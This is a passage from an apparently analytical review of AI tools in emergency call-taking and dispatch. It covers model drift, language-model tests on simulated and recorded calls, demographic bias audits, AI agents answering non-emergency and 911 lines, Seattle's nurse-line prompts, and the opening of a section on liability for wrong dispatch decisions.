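### Watching for drift

A model's accuracy can drift if staff change how they write their notes or if different kinds of patients call. For instance, if staff adopted a new abbreviation for breathlessness after the model was trained, the model could not use it to predict risk. The trial's data monitoring committee checked for drift by tracking the correlation between the tool's scores and the patients' later NEWS, without looking at which group each patient was in.

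Early in the trial, the committee saw signs that accuracy might be falling, and the researchers retrained the model on newer data on 1 December 2021. They retrained it again on 1 June 2024, when the second centre joined. According to the 2019 study, a model from one region was unlikely to work well in another without retraining, because local practice affects the data. For example, oxygen treatment is a weaker sign of serious illness where crews give oxygen freely. The trial result therefore combines three versions of the model, which differed only in their training data.

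The researchers found no steady decline in accuracy after each update. The estimated monthly change in the correlation was close to zero, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.01. This interval does not rule out a slow but serious decline. The second version was in use for 30 months, and losing 0.01 a month over that time would lower the correlation by 0.3, a large fall for a correlation.

Monitoring was relatively easy in this trial because crews measure most patients' vital signs soon after dispatch. A service checking a cardiac arrest model would have to wait much longer to collect enough cases. The trial also had a comparison group of patients whose place in the queue was not influenced by the tool. A service that uses the tool for every decision loses this group unless it keeps hiding the ranking in some cases.

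Staff behaviour can drift too. The odds that a dispatcher followed the ranking fell by an estimated 2% a month, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If the fall was real, the odds dropped by roughly half or more over the whole trial. Dispatchers' accuracy without the ranking did not change over time, so there is no sign that they learned anything from the tool that helped them when it was hidden.

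### Advice on request and unrequested alarms

In Copenhagen, unrequested alerts did not significantly improve the recognition of cardiac arrest. The Swedish dispatchers asked for the ranking when they had to choose, and mostly followed it. Requested advice may be easier to use because it does not interrupt a conversation and the person who asks for it is ready to act.

The trial did not test this, because no group received the ranking without asking for it. The two tools also differed in other ways that could explain the results. A call-taker who accepted a false cardiac arrest alert could send an ambulance and a doctor to someone who did not need them. In the Swedish trial, an ambulance was going to one of the waiting patients in any case, so following the ranking required no extra vehicle. The Swedish dispatchers were also choosing between low-priority patients and could take a few minutes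 to decide.

Research on other decision support gives some reason to expect the opposite. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) includes three studies that compared automatic advice with advice on demand. Health workers followed recommended practice more often when the advice appeared automatically, by a median of 22.2 percentage points. The reviewers had low confidence in this figure, and the findings of earlier reviews conflict on whether automatic advice works better. Most of the review's trials took place in outpatient clinics, where an unexpected message is less disruptive than during an emergency call.

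A weakness of giving advice only on request is that staff may not ask for it. During the Swedish trial, 12,650 potentially eligible patients waited more than 30 minutes for an ambulance to be sent. Dispatchers entered 4,207 patients into comparisons, counting repeats. Many of the remaining patients may have been unsuitable for comparison, so the gap does not measure how often dispatchers forgot or chose not to use the tool.

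Asking for advice does not make people more critical of it either. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked participants difficult questions about details in films and gave some of them access to AI advice that was usually wrong. In one experiment, participants who could request the advice declined to answer 2% of the questions, compared with 32% for those without AI. In another, where the advice appeared automatically, the figures were 1% and 35%. Small payments for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones led participants to request the advice less often and answer more accurately, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

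Film trivia is very different from dispatch, and the participants had little other information to rely on. A dispatcher can check a ranking with the nurse who spoke to the caller, but must first notice a reason to doubt it.

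## Language models tested on emergency calls

The Copenhagen and Swedish tools each produced a number, which the computer turned into an alert or a ranking. A large language model can instead produce text, such as a summary of the call or the next question to ask. Researchers have mostly tested these models on written requests, invented calls and old recordings.

### From sound to suggestion

A generative assistant usually works in stages. Speech recognition turns the call into a transcript, and another program may label which words came from the caller. The language model receives the transcript along with written instructions and sometimes excerpts from the service's protocol. It then produces the text shown on the call-taker's screen. Each stage depends on the one before, so an early error carries through to the end.

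Suppose a caller says, "Uh, he is not breathing." If speech recognition drops the word "not", the language model receives "Uh, he is breathing" and may suggest turning the patient on his side instead of starting compressions. A capable model might detect a conflict with a later remark that he has gone blue and suggest asking again, but it cannot recover the missing word from the transcript.

The usual measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. Dropping "not" from the caller's five-word sentence gives an error rate of 20%, and so does dropping "uh". The measure therefore gives the same weight to a harmless error and one that reverses the meaning.

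On simulated French emergency calls, the best speech recogniser got about one word in six wrong (a word error rate of 16.1%), according to the 2026 review by Lee and colleagues. Its developers had tuned it on calls of the same kind. The error rate was 24.8% for a baseline system and 35.8% for Whisper, OpenAI's general speech recogniser.

The recordings were probably easier to transcribe than real calls. *Simsamu dataset* describes 61 of them, lasting 3 hours 15 minutes, in which trainee emergency doctors took turns playing the caller and the doctor. Each caller adopted one of seven randomly drawn manners, including frightened, angry and incomprehensible. A trainee acting frightened still knows the medical vocabulary and may not speak like someone whose child has stopped breathing. The microphone also picked up the doctor's voice directly, while the caller's voice came through a telephone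 line and a loudspeaker. The error rate for the caller, whose words matter most, may therefore be higher than the average.

On Brazilian emergency calls, the best of three speech recognition systems had an error rate of 42.1%. The researchers' classifier could still sort the calls into four complaint types with reasonable accuracy. A call usually contains several clues to its broad category, so software can miss many words and still categorize it correctly, but it has fewer chances to get a house number right.

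Background noise makes transcription worse. In *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues*, Moser, Stanic and Sariyar tested six systems on 99 German dialogues spoken by synthetic voices, with four kinds of noise at five volumes. When the noise was louder than the speech, the error rate was 19.6 percentage points higher than in the quietest recordings. Noise from crowded indoor spaces reduced accuracy more than traffic noise did, and caused errors such as "intranasal" for "intravenous".

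Specialised training did not guarantee a good result. The worst of the six systems was one its developers had tuned on about 1.6 hours of German rescue conversations, while the best was trained on several thousand hours of speech in many dialects.

Moser and colleagues also calculated a separate error rate for medical terms, but counted only diagnoses, procedures and drugs. They left out everyday descriptions such as "collapsed" and "short of breath" because they were studying paramedics' records. A call centre would need to emphasise those descriptions instead, since callers often describe breathing but rarely name a procedure.

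### What researchers have studied

Lee and colleagues searched for studies of AI in medical call-taking and dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026. Of the 18 they found, only two used a large language model as the main model. Two others were the randomised trials in Copenhagen and Sweden, which did not test generative assistants. The reviewers excluded preprints and conference papers, where much AI research first appears, so there is more work on language models than they counted.

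Eleven of the 18 studies developed a model and tested it on past data. None of the 11 tested the model on independent data, such as calls from another service (external validation), or checked whether its predicted risks matched what happened (calibration). If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 callers a 20% risk of serious illness, about 20 of them should be seriously ill. A model can rank patients well by risk and still be badly calibrated. Dispatchers using a threshold based on its predicted risks would then send too many ambulances or too few.

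The reviewers rated all 11 studies at high risk of bias. One South African model was 95% accurate, but it was tested on only 20 cases, so one more mistake would have reduced its accuracy to 90%. In Singapore, a model assigned the right level of urgency more often than call-centre staff (60.8% against 47.6%) and reduced over-triage, but under-triage rose from 6.7% to 8.1%.

### Which patient should go first?

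One of the two language-model studies looked at a choice much like the one in the Swedish trial. In *Use of a large language model (LLM) for ambulance dispatch and triage*, Shekhar, Kimbrell and colleagues (2024) divided 392 real ambulance requests from a large American city into 98 groups of four. They asked GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model with no special training for the task, which patient in each group should come first. A panel of experienced critical care paramedics voted on the same groups.

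| Paramedics' vote | Groups | Model made the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 48 | 45 (93.8%) |
| Split | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| All groups | 98 | 75 (76.5%) |

Random choices would have matched the panel about a quarter of the time, so the model clearly extracted useful information from the requests. But it did best when the experienced paramedics all picked the same patient. A dispatcher would probably pick that patient too, and so would need the least help with these cases.

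The 60% is also hard to interpret because, if the paramedics disagreed among themselves, a model that sided with the minority was not necessarily wrong. The study compared opinions and did not check which patient turned out to be sickest, whereas the Swedish trial at least used vital signs. The model worked from a written request type, so the study did not test whether it could follow a conversation.

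### A language model at both ends of the line

The other study, *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), simulated whole calls, with GPT-4o playing both the caller and the call-taker. The researchers built 50 cases from American hospital records and gave each one two different callers, such as a relative and a bystander, for a total of 100 calls.

Before each turn by the simulated call-taker, the system updated a summary of the conversation and chose one of 32 complaints. It then retrieved the rules for that complaint and produced one question or instruction. If it had too little information to choose a complaint, it used a fallback category. The rules prohibited diagnoses and treatment advice from outside the protocol.

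Four physicians rated the transcripts. They judged that the system contacted the right other services, such as police or poison control, in 94% of calls, gave advice in 91%, and told the caller to ring back if necessary in 97%. They rated the number of questions less favorably, as merely acceptable in 37% of calls. The physicians differed significantly in their ratings of whether the system had contacted the right services, so the 94% figure depends partly on who did the rating.

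The simulation left out much of what makes emergency calls difficult. Every caller was at "123 Main Street", although finding the right address was the main problem in Washington's 911 calls. The simulation included no background noise or speech recognition. The same language model produced both sides of the conversation, so the questions may have been easier for the simulated caller to follow than for a real one. The researchers imitated limited English by prompting the model to use short phrases and make grammatical errors, which does not test translation or mixed-language speech.

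A simulation like this is more useful for comparing ways of asking a question. In one experiment, Li and colleagues varied only the wording on the same cases. Asking one question at a time got better ratings than asking several at once. A service could use such a result to choose which wording to test on people.

GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o date from 2024 and are far behind the best models of late 2026. Their scores were mostly high, and a current model would probably do better on the same tasks. The tests would still be limited, because they involved no real callers and no call-takers using the output.

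### Demographic bias in police priorities

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detail about a person's religion, sex or race changed the priority that language models gave a police call. They wrote 15 pairs of transcripts that were identical except for that detail. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, assigned each call one of five priority levels. Each model rated every version 30 times in each of two languages, for a total of 19,800 answers.

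The detail made almost no difference in the six pairs about violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a street fight. The average shift was 0.015 of a level in these pairs and 0.207 in the other nine, where the right priority was less obvious. The table shows four of those nine. A shift of +0.39 would result if 39 calls in 100 moved up one level and the rest did not change.

| Call | Detail changed | Shift in English | Shift in Mandarin |
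|---|---|---|---|
| Man leaves a backpack at a subway station | Muslim dress or name added | +0.39 | +0.23 |
| Man with a backpack stands near a monument | Muslim dress or name added | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| Caller followed home by a stranger | Female victim instead of male | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Caller followed home by a man | Man described as Black | −0.22 | −0.11 |

The models did not consistently treat minorities as more dangerous. Signs of Muslim identity raised the priority of one suspicious call and lowered that of another. Describing the pursuer as Black lowered the priority, which would leave the frightened caller waiting longer for the police. Guey and colleagues cite the opposite pattern for human dispatchers and suggest that training meant to prevent racist answers may have overcorrected.

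The effect varied about eightfold between models, from an average of 0.033 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.269 for DeepSeek V3.2. The average shift for gender was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, while the shift for race was about half as large. An English-only test would have missed much of the gender bias. A service needs to test the exact model it plans to use, in each language its callers speak.

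The audit measured consistency, not accuracy, so it cannot show which version of a call received the right priority. A model can show no bias in a call and still get the priority wrong. The researchers wrote the office hostage call as an example of the highest level, Echo, but they report that every model put the violent calls one level lower, at Delta.

The statistical tests probably also overstate how certain the smaller differences are. Guey and colleagues set the models to give the most predictable answer each time. They varied only the opening and closing phrases, using each of ten pairs three times, so the 30 repetitions provided little more information than ten would have. The large shifts would still be statistically significant after accounting for this, but those near a tenth of a level might not be.

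### First-aid instructions written by models

Early chatbots gave poor instructions for telephone CPR. Mass General Brigham's *Study finds limitations to CPR directions given by artificial intelligence voice assistants* reported that voice assistants gave inconsistent directions. *Large Language Models in Cardiology* describes another early test, in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot played the call-taker. When the bystander was unsure whether the patient was breathing, Bing failed to ask for the address in 5 of 10 runs.

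Later models did better but still left out some advice. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management* (West, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five written emergencies, three times each. Both recognised every emergency and gave generally safe advice, but GPT-4o failed to recommend naloxone for an opioid overdose. Claude scored 2.0 out of 2 for its first-aid advice and GPT-4o scored 1.5. Claude had written the first drafts of the cases, which may have helped it, and a single researcher scored the answers.

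The strongest result comes from ChatCPR, a coaching tool that researchers described in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in May 2026. According to MedCity News, they built it from training materials for 911 staff and CPR guidelines, using a relatively small language model. Labcompare's *AI Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in CPR Coaching for Bystanders* reports that the comparison with human call-takers used recordings of 12 real 911 calls. The figures for ChatCPR and the call-takers come from *ChatCPR Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* (McQuarrie, 2026), and those for general models come from The Doctor Will See You Now.

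| | Basic steps covered | Advanced steps covered |
|---|---|---|
| Call-takers | 85% | 63% |
| General models | 79% to 97% | 61% to 75% |
| ChatCPR | 100% | 99% |

The advanced steps included telling the caller to let the chest rise fully between compressions. ChatCPR's near-perfect score shows that even a modest model can reproduce a guideline when its designers supply the right material, but not that bystanders would perform better CPR. In the Spanish simulation, half the callers put their hands in the wrong place even though every call-taker told them where to press.

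More complete instructions may not be better. In the Seattle trial, more callers received the full instructions when these left out rescue breaths. A call-taker may omit an advanced step by mistake or because they decided that a struggling caller could not take in any more, but either omission counts as a failure on a checklist. To find out which instructions work, researchers would have to measure the compressions that untrained callers who do not know the script perform on a manikin.

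Very small models remain much weaker. *HandsOnAid* (Salvi, Muna and Mushfique, 2026) describes an assistant that runs offline on a phone, and tests seven versions of it on 41 questions. The best version scored 2.51 out of 5. For 8 of its 41 answers, at least one of four AI judges flagged dangerous advice. A medical professional who scored a sample of the answers gave similar marks. Having the small model check its own answers for danger did not raise its average score. These results reflect the limits of a model small enough for a phone, and are weak evidence of how well a model on a call centre's server would perform.

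Salvi and colleagues scored answers against Australian and New Zealand guidelines, which call for back blows and chest thrusts when someone is choking. An answer that recommended abdominal thrusts could score no more than 1, although American guidelines recommend them after back blows. Whatever its size, a model trained on text from many countries could therefore give a caller in Sydney an American choking instruction that counts as dangerous there, unless the service ties the model to the local protocol.

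Researchers have tested more recent models on related medical tasks, but not in live emergency calls. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared the decisions of seven models from 2025 with those of doctors for 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. The best model chose the same urgency level as the doctors 61.7% of the time. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 written cases.

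### Invented details and missing ones

A language model can add a plausible detail that nobody mentioned, which researchers call a hallucination. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving the model the relevant protocol at each turn, but they did not measure how often it still hallucinated or compare it with a model without these restrictions. The physicians' high ratings do not show how often it hallucinated either, because the questionnaire did not ask them to check each statement against the case.

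Omissions are harder to notice because the remaining text can be true. Suppose a caller says that her father has hit his head, is talking normally and takes blood thinners. The summary "head injury, alert, talking" would be accurate but would omit the blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous. None of the 18 studies in the review by Lee and colleagues tested summaries of emergency calls, so the review provides no basis for estimating how often this happens. The missing naloxone advice and address request show that models can leave out essential steps, but an error rate for instructions cannot be used to estimate the error rate for summaries.

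To measure both kinds of error, reviewers would need to list the important facts in a recording before seeing the summary. They could then count the facts missing from the summary and the statements in it that the call did not support. They would need to work from the recording rather than a transcript, because a summary can accurately repeat a transcription error.

### Delay

Li and colleagues report that their simulated call-taker responded in 1.8 seconds in life-threatening cases, but they calculated this from the number of utterances rather than measuring how long the computer took. Salvi and colleagues measured the delay on a Pixel 7 Pro phone, where the first text appeared after 6.9 seconds and the full answer after 14.9 seconds.

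A server would be much faster than a phone, but the delay in a call centre also includes waiting for the caller to finish a sentence, transcribing it and reading the suggestion. The phone's answers averaged 48 words. At 240 words a minute, a call-taker would need 12 seconds to read one, and the caller might still be talking during that time. In Copenhagen, acting immediately on every alert would have gained only about 20 seconds on average, so a delay of this size could use up most of that gain.

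### Translation errors

The clearest evidence about translation comes from an American 911 centre that accepts text messages in 55 languages and translates them automatically. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) describe their visit to the centre in *LLMs in the Real World*. Two colleagues who work with immigrants tried the service in their own languages, Arabic and Nepali, and both had problems.

The system supported only Modern Standard Arabic, a formal variety that people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. The colleague who tried it was not sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. A test on correctly written standard sentences could have missed both problems.

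The person sending the message does not see the translation or which language the system detected, and is not told that a machine is translating. The call-taker sees both the original and the translation but usually cannot read the original, so neither person is well placed to catch an error. No human translator checks the messages, and the software supplier had given the centre no evaluation data. Court and colleagues tried only a small set of phrases during their visit and could not confirm exactly which model the service used, so they could identify ways it can fail but not how often it does.

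### Whether call-takers would catch the errors

Lee and colleagues call for training and safeguards against automation bias, which may lead a call-taker to follow a wrong suggestion or to leave out a question because the assistant did not suggest it. A missed question is harder for a reviewer to detect because the recording contains no bad advice.

None of the language-model studies described here measured whether working call-takers relied too much on generated text during a call. The nearest evidence from dispatch is the Swedish trial, where dispatchers followed low-confidence rankings almost as often as high-confidence ones, which suggests that a warning label may not make staff more careful. Staff do not always defer to a machine, since Copenhagen's call-takers passed over many correct alerts. But in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people readily accepted bad advice.

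Generated text may be harder to check than an alert or a ranking. A call-taker can check a "Suspect cardiac arrest" alert by asking about breathing again. To check a summary, the call-taker has to remember the conversation or reread the transcript, which uses some of the time the summary was meant to save.

Researchers could measure the effect in simulated calls by putting a known error, such as the wrong floor of a building or a missing allergy, into some of the summaries. Call-takers also forget and mishear things on their own, so the researchers would need a comparison group working without the assistant. They would then compare the number of uncorrected errors in the two groups, including on calls where the assistant was right and may have prevented a mistake.

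## Generative systems now used in call centres

Staff shortages are pushing American 911 centres towards AI. More than a third of centres in a 2023 industry survey had vacancy rates above 30%, according to Milwaukee Magazine's *Waukesha County is Leading Wisconsin*. Replacing staff is slow and takes instructors away from answering calls, because training one call-taker can take up to 720 hours of one-to-one instruction (Chen and Ma, *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI*, 2026).

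Carey's *Survey* (2026), published in December, reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on answers from 740 emergency communications professionals. The figure covers all kinds of AI and counts centres that are only evaluating a product as well as those that rely on one every day. Respondents thought centres should start by using AI for routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

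A survey in Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* found that 42% of centres did not use AI but were interested in it. Among centres that had adopted AI, a quarter used live transcription, 19% used translation, and 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants.

### Training simulators

Training simulators are the use furthest from emergency decisions because no real caller is on the line. In Nashville, trainers choose a type of incident, the circumstances and one of 100 caller profiles, such as a panicked person who speaks little English. A language model then plays the caller over the same telephone equipment used for real calls. Afterwards, the trainee gets a report showing which protocol steps they completed or missed, and quality assurance staff check it against the recording. Trainees can opt out at any time.

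Marking the trainee's performance was difficult for a language model alone. The centre's protocols contain 1,651 requirements, many of which apply only in certain circumstances. When the researchers gave one model, Llama 3.2, a transcript and the marking rules, its success rate fell from 78% to 42% as the text grew from 1,800 to 3,000 tokens (word fragments).

They therefore gave the language model only narrow questions and left the rest to a conventional program. One rule requires the call-taker to ask for the address within the first three turns. The language model judges whether each turn asks for an address, and the program checks whether that happened in time. Another rule applies only if the patient is not breathing normally, in which case the program looks for each step of the CPR instructions. If a mark is wrong, staff can trace it to a particular judgement or rule.

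On 1,244 real calls, this method agreed with expert reviewers 94.3% to 95.9% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the best method using only a language model. Protocols require an average of 15.6 actions, so if the researchers counted agreement action by action, the system and the experts would still disagree on about six to nine actions in every ten calls.

Over six months, 190 people used the simulator in 1,120 sessions. The system logged 98,429 user interactions, which are individual events rather than conversations, or about 88 per session. The logs also contain 5,244 minutes of audio. If that covers every session, the average session lasted less than five minutes and the average user practised for about 28 minutes, less than 0.1% of 720 hours.

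On harder scenarios, trainees scored lower and blamed the system more often. Reviewers found that 28% of reported system errors were the trainee's own mistakes. One trainee asked for an address, heard "123 Main Street" and moved on without verifying it, then complained about getting no credit for verification. Reviewers did not blame the trainee for the other 72%, which is a good reason to have staff check the marks.

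The researchers later changed the reports to include both what trainees had done well and what they had missed. Among users given the most complex scenarios, the share of sessions completed rose from 76% to 89%. This increase does not show that trainees learned more, and Chen and Ma acknowledge that they have not measured whether practice with the simulator improves performance on live calls.

### Scoring recorded calls

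Software can also mark real calls after they end. Milwaukee and Long Beach, California, use GovWorx's CommsCoach. *Milwaukee Infusing AI Into 911 Emergency Calls* (Jannene, 2026) reports that Milwaukee uses it to run training scenarios and to check every recorded call, including whether the call-taker asked questions in the right order. Trainers used to pick calls at random to check. Milwaukee pays $64,000 a year, which the centre's director says is a third of the full price.

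Long Beach receives about 600,000 calls a year. A national standard calls for reviewing at least 2% of them, or 12,000, and supervisors used to do this by hand. *Long Beach to use new AI program to review 911 dispatch calls* (Buono, 2026) describes a pilot in which software scores every call for professionalism, tone, follow-up questions and judgement. Supervisors review the calls the software flags and coach the staff involved. Each score also counts towards the employee's evaluation. GovWorx says about 250 other centres use the product.

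Neither article gives figures for the accuracy of the scores. Errors in 1% of them would affect 6,000 Long Beach calls a year. A supervisor who listens to a flagged call can correct an unfairly low score, but supervisors would find badly handled calls that scored well only by continuing to review some unflagged calls at random.

Tone and judgement are also harder to check than the rules in Nashville. Reviewers can easily agree on whether a call-taker asked for the address in the first three turns, but may disagree about whether the call-taker sounded impatient or sensibly firm. As with older compliance scores, a high mark does not show that the patient got the right priority.

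### Answering non-emergency lines

Many centres also have a non-emergency line for matters such as noise complaints and parking, and the same staff often answer both. An AI agent on the non-emergency line speaks to the caller directly, so at first no call-taker is listening.

Ava, made by the Seattle company Aurelian, is the agent that appears most often in news reports. It handled more than 35,000 calls within months in Lake County, Indiana, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). Lake County Emergency Communications says its staff answer more than 670,000 calls a year. If "months" means half a year, Ava handled about a tenth as many calls as staff answer in that time.

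Snohomish County, Washington, has used Ava since 2024 for more than 220,000 calls, some of which could previously have waited 10 to 15 minutes, according to the television station KIRO 7. Other centres are starting now. Boulder, Colorado, announced in October 2026 that an agent called Ashley, built on technology from the police equipment maker Axon, would answer its police non-emergency line, as Ankeney reports in *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). A centre in Oregon that takes around 500,000 calls a year for 32 agencies is testing an agent too, according to Norcross (2026), in *Have a non-emergency?*

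Some people ring these lines with emergencies, so the agent has to recognise them. In La Crosse County, Wisconsin, certain keywords trigger an immediate transfer to a 911 dispatcher, and callers can ask for a person at any point, Police1 reports. In Clark County, Washington, the agent, Ava, transfers the call when the caller describes "an emergency or a situation requiring immediate response", according to *Meet AVA*, a page from CRESA, the county's emergency centre. Ava also passes the details it has collected to the call-taker.

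When reporters called Waukesha County's non-emergency line and mentioned chest pain, Ava transferred them and told them they could also hang up and dial 911, according to CBS 58's *Waukesha County dispatch center to use AI to answer non-emergency calls*. This was one test, with an obvious symptom that keywords would catch. A real case in Snohomish County was harder. A woman called because her husband was stuck in a chair lift between floors, and Ava transferred the call because she mentioned that he had an underlying health condition. The case, reported in FOX 13's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*, does not show what would have happened if she had not mentioned it.

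Asking for a person may not fully protect a caller whose emergency the automated agent has missed. In Arlington County's system, callers who opt out join the non-emergency queue, according to *Use of AI for Non Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*. They would wait behind people with routine questions.

Centres and vendors mostly publish figures on how much work the agents save. The table draws on Snohomish County 911's *About SNO911*, NTIA's *Improving 911 operations with artificial intelligence*, FOX 35's *Volusia County using AI to help with non-emergency calls* and a press release from Aurelian.

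| Place | Reported figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Snohomish County, Washington | Non-emergency calls reaching dispatchers cut by "up to 70% or more" | The centre |
| Monterey County, California | 2,920 of 9,635 calls (30%) closed without a call-taker in April 2024 | The centre's director |
| Volusia County, Florida | 98.5% of non-emergency reports resolved | County officials |
| Aurelian's customers | 70% of non-emergency calls automated, saving three hours of dispatchers' time a day | The vendor |

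These percentages are not comparable, because each centre can choose which calls count as non-emergency and when they count as resolved. If a caller with an unrecognised emergency hangs up in frustration, the system might record the call as resolved.

None of the figures measures the miss rate, the share of real emergencies that the agent failed to transfer. The closest is from Snohomish County, where Ava flagged 149 of roughly 2,500 calls as possible emergencies during the first 48 hours of a severe storm. The miss rate would be under 1% if all 149 were real and Ava missed only one other, but 20% if 100 were real and it missed 25 others. To measure the miss rate, the centre would have to listen to calls that Ava did not transfer and check whether those callers later rang 911 or needed an ambulance.

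Many emergencies could be missed even if the error is rare. If Ava had failed to recognise an emergency in one in 1,000 of Lake County's 35,000 calls, about 35 people would have been affected.

### An agent on the 911 line in New Orleans

New Orleans also lets an AI agent answer some calls to the 911 line itself. According to WWL's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handled some 911 calls*, a single car crash there can bring in 20 or more calls, and someone calling about a heart attack may have to wait behind them.

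*No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), a statement from OPCD, the agency that runs the centre, contains the rules for the agent. The agent takes a call only if someone has already reported a crash, the new caller is within 200 metres of it, and every call-taker is busy. It asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. If the caller says yes, the agent says the centre knows about the crash and asks callers who were involved or have more information to stay on the line. Callers who give any other answer, in any language, return to the queue for a human call-taker.

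The centre is about 40% short of full staffing, and its director, Karl Fasold, estimates that the agent saves at least two hours of call-taker time a day, according to Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*. The centre does not explicitly tell callers that they are speaking to an AI, although the voice is obviously not human. OPCD says it audits the agent heavily but gives no results. The audits could check for missed reports of a second crash on the same street. If the agent asks whether a caller is reporting the first crash, the caller could assume the question is about the new one, answer yes and hang up, and the centre might never learn of it.

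The agent also answered the first two 911 calls about the Bourbon Street terrorist attack of January 2025, in which a man drove a truck into a crowd. It passed both callers to a person, but the centre classified the attack as a hit-and-run crash for about 20 seconds. Government Technology does not say whether the agent or a person chose that label. A human call-taker who heard that a truck had hit people might well have chosen it.

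It is also unclear why the agent answered those calls. Under OPCD's stated rules, it should take calls only after someone has reported a crash, so it should not have taken the first calls about an attack unless another crash nearby was still open. Government Technology's description of the system omits the condition that all call-takers must be busy, so the rules may have changed, or one of the accounts may be incomplete.

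News reports can exaggerate what these systems do. In August 2026 the Shreveport Times reported that AI rather than people would answer New Orleans' 911 calls. The newspaper corrected the story, but the New York Post, Fox and Newsweek had already run similar versions, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026).

### Transcripts, translations and checklists during emergency calls

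Live transcription and translation give the call-taker text during an emergency call. A call-taker who has heard the caller can ignore a mistake in the transcript, but usually cannot check a translation. The adoption surveys count the centres that use these tools but do not measure the tools' error rates. Vendors' language counts do not indicate accuracy either. Aurelian advertises more than 35 languages for Ava, but the 911 text service that Court and colleagues visited had problems with everyday Arabic and Nepali despite offering 55 languages.

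Aurelian is also testing Cora, an assistant for real 911 calls, in Snohomish County. Cora shows the call-taker a live transcript and a checklist based on the centre's own procedures. If Ava detects an emergency on the non-emergency line, the caller's details, the location, the type of incident and key statements carry over into Cora's checklist. Aurelian says in its own press release that early results show faster intake.

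Carrying details over saves the caller from repeating them, but it could also carry over a mistake. If Ava records a house number incorrectly, the call-taker will see an address already filled in and may not ask for it again. Centres that use Ava and Cora together could prevent this by adopting SECAmb's rule that callers must always repeat the address, though this would take a few more seconds.

Other centres may soon get similar tools. Milwaukee's director has said the city will announce technology that works in real time. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications*, from the professional association APCO International, reports that the association has partnered with GovWorx to add APCO's dispatch protocols to a product called CommsCoach ASSIST.

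### Prompts to send fewer ambulances in Seattle

Seattle's system comes closest to an emergency decision. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) describes the city fire department's use of software from Corti, the company behind the Copenhagen alerts. The department first used it to check completed calls. Since December 2023 the software has monitored all 911 medical calls and shown a message when it classifies one as suitable for a nurse advice line. The messages are pop-up alerts, like those in Copenhagen, rather than long generated texts. The call-taker makes the decision, and the department does not penalise staff for ignoring a prompt.

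A false alert in Copenhagen could send an ambulance unnecessarily, while one in Seattle could keep an ambulance from someone who needed it. Seattle's nurse line is exempt from the city's usual standards for ambulance response times. Some callers may wait hours, and the city does not track those waits.

The department wanted the prompts to make call-takers more consistent in choosing which patients to refer. Its medical director, Michael Sayre, told a symposium in 2025 that this had not happened, but he considered the system validated and wanted to extend it to more serious calls. Referrals to the nurse line rose by 32%, rather than the 50% given in an earlier Corti press release. This rise does not show that call-takers made better decisions, because the extra patients could include people who needed an ambulance as well as people who needed only advice.

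OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, links the software to delayed responses and a wrongful death lawsuit. The lawsuit that Beekman describes concerns Pamela Hogan, who called 911 in 2022, was referred to the nurse line and waited more than ten hours for an ambulance. She was later found dead in her apartment. The live prompts began in 2023, so they cannot have caused her referral.

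The department did not tell callers about the software, and the city never reviewed it under its surveillance ordinance. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that the department began using live prompts without addressing a 2019 memo, which had warned that AI could introduce bias related to accent, disability and race. Experts have called on the city to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation.

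The department has no figures on whether the prompts improve outcomes for callers. According to FireRescue1, city council member Bob Kettle said residents want to know whether they will get a response and how long it will take. The city could start by recording both for everyone it refers to the nurse line. It could also count how many of those patients enter hospital within 24 hours, as the Danish video trial did for patients who were not sent an ambulance. It could then compare the results for callers with different accents, disabilities and racial backgrounds.

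## Liability for a wrong dispatch decision

People harmed by a wrong dispatch decision, or their families, can sue for compensation. In a negligence claim, they must show that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. A public emergency service may have immunity, meaning it does not have to pay even if it was careless. The law differs greatly between countries and between American states. None of the judgments below concerns AI that helps to set priorities, so applying them to such a tool is partly guesswork.

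Suppose a woman rings at 20:00 because her father has fallen and hit his head. She says his headache is getting worse and he takes blood thinners. The centre's protocol gives a head injury higher priority if the patient takes blood thinners, but a generative assistant leaves them out of its summary and suggests a low priority. The call-taker accepts the suggestion and tells the daughter that an ambulance is on its way. She has a car outside but waits for the ambulance, which arrives at 21:40. Her father dies that night from bleeding inside his skull.

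### The call-taker and the centre in the United States

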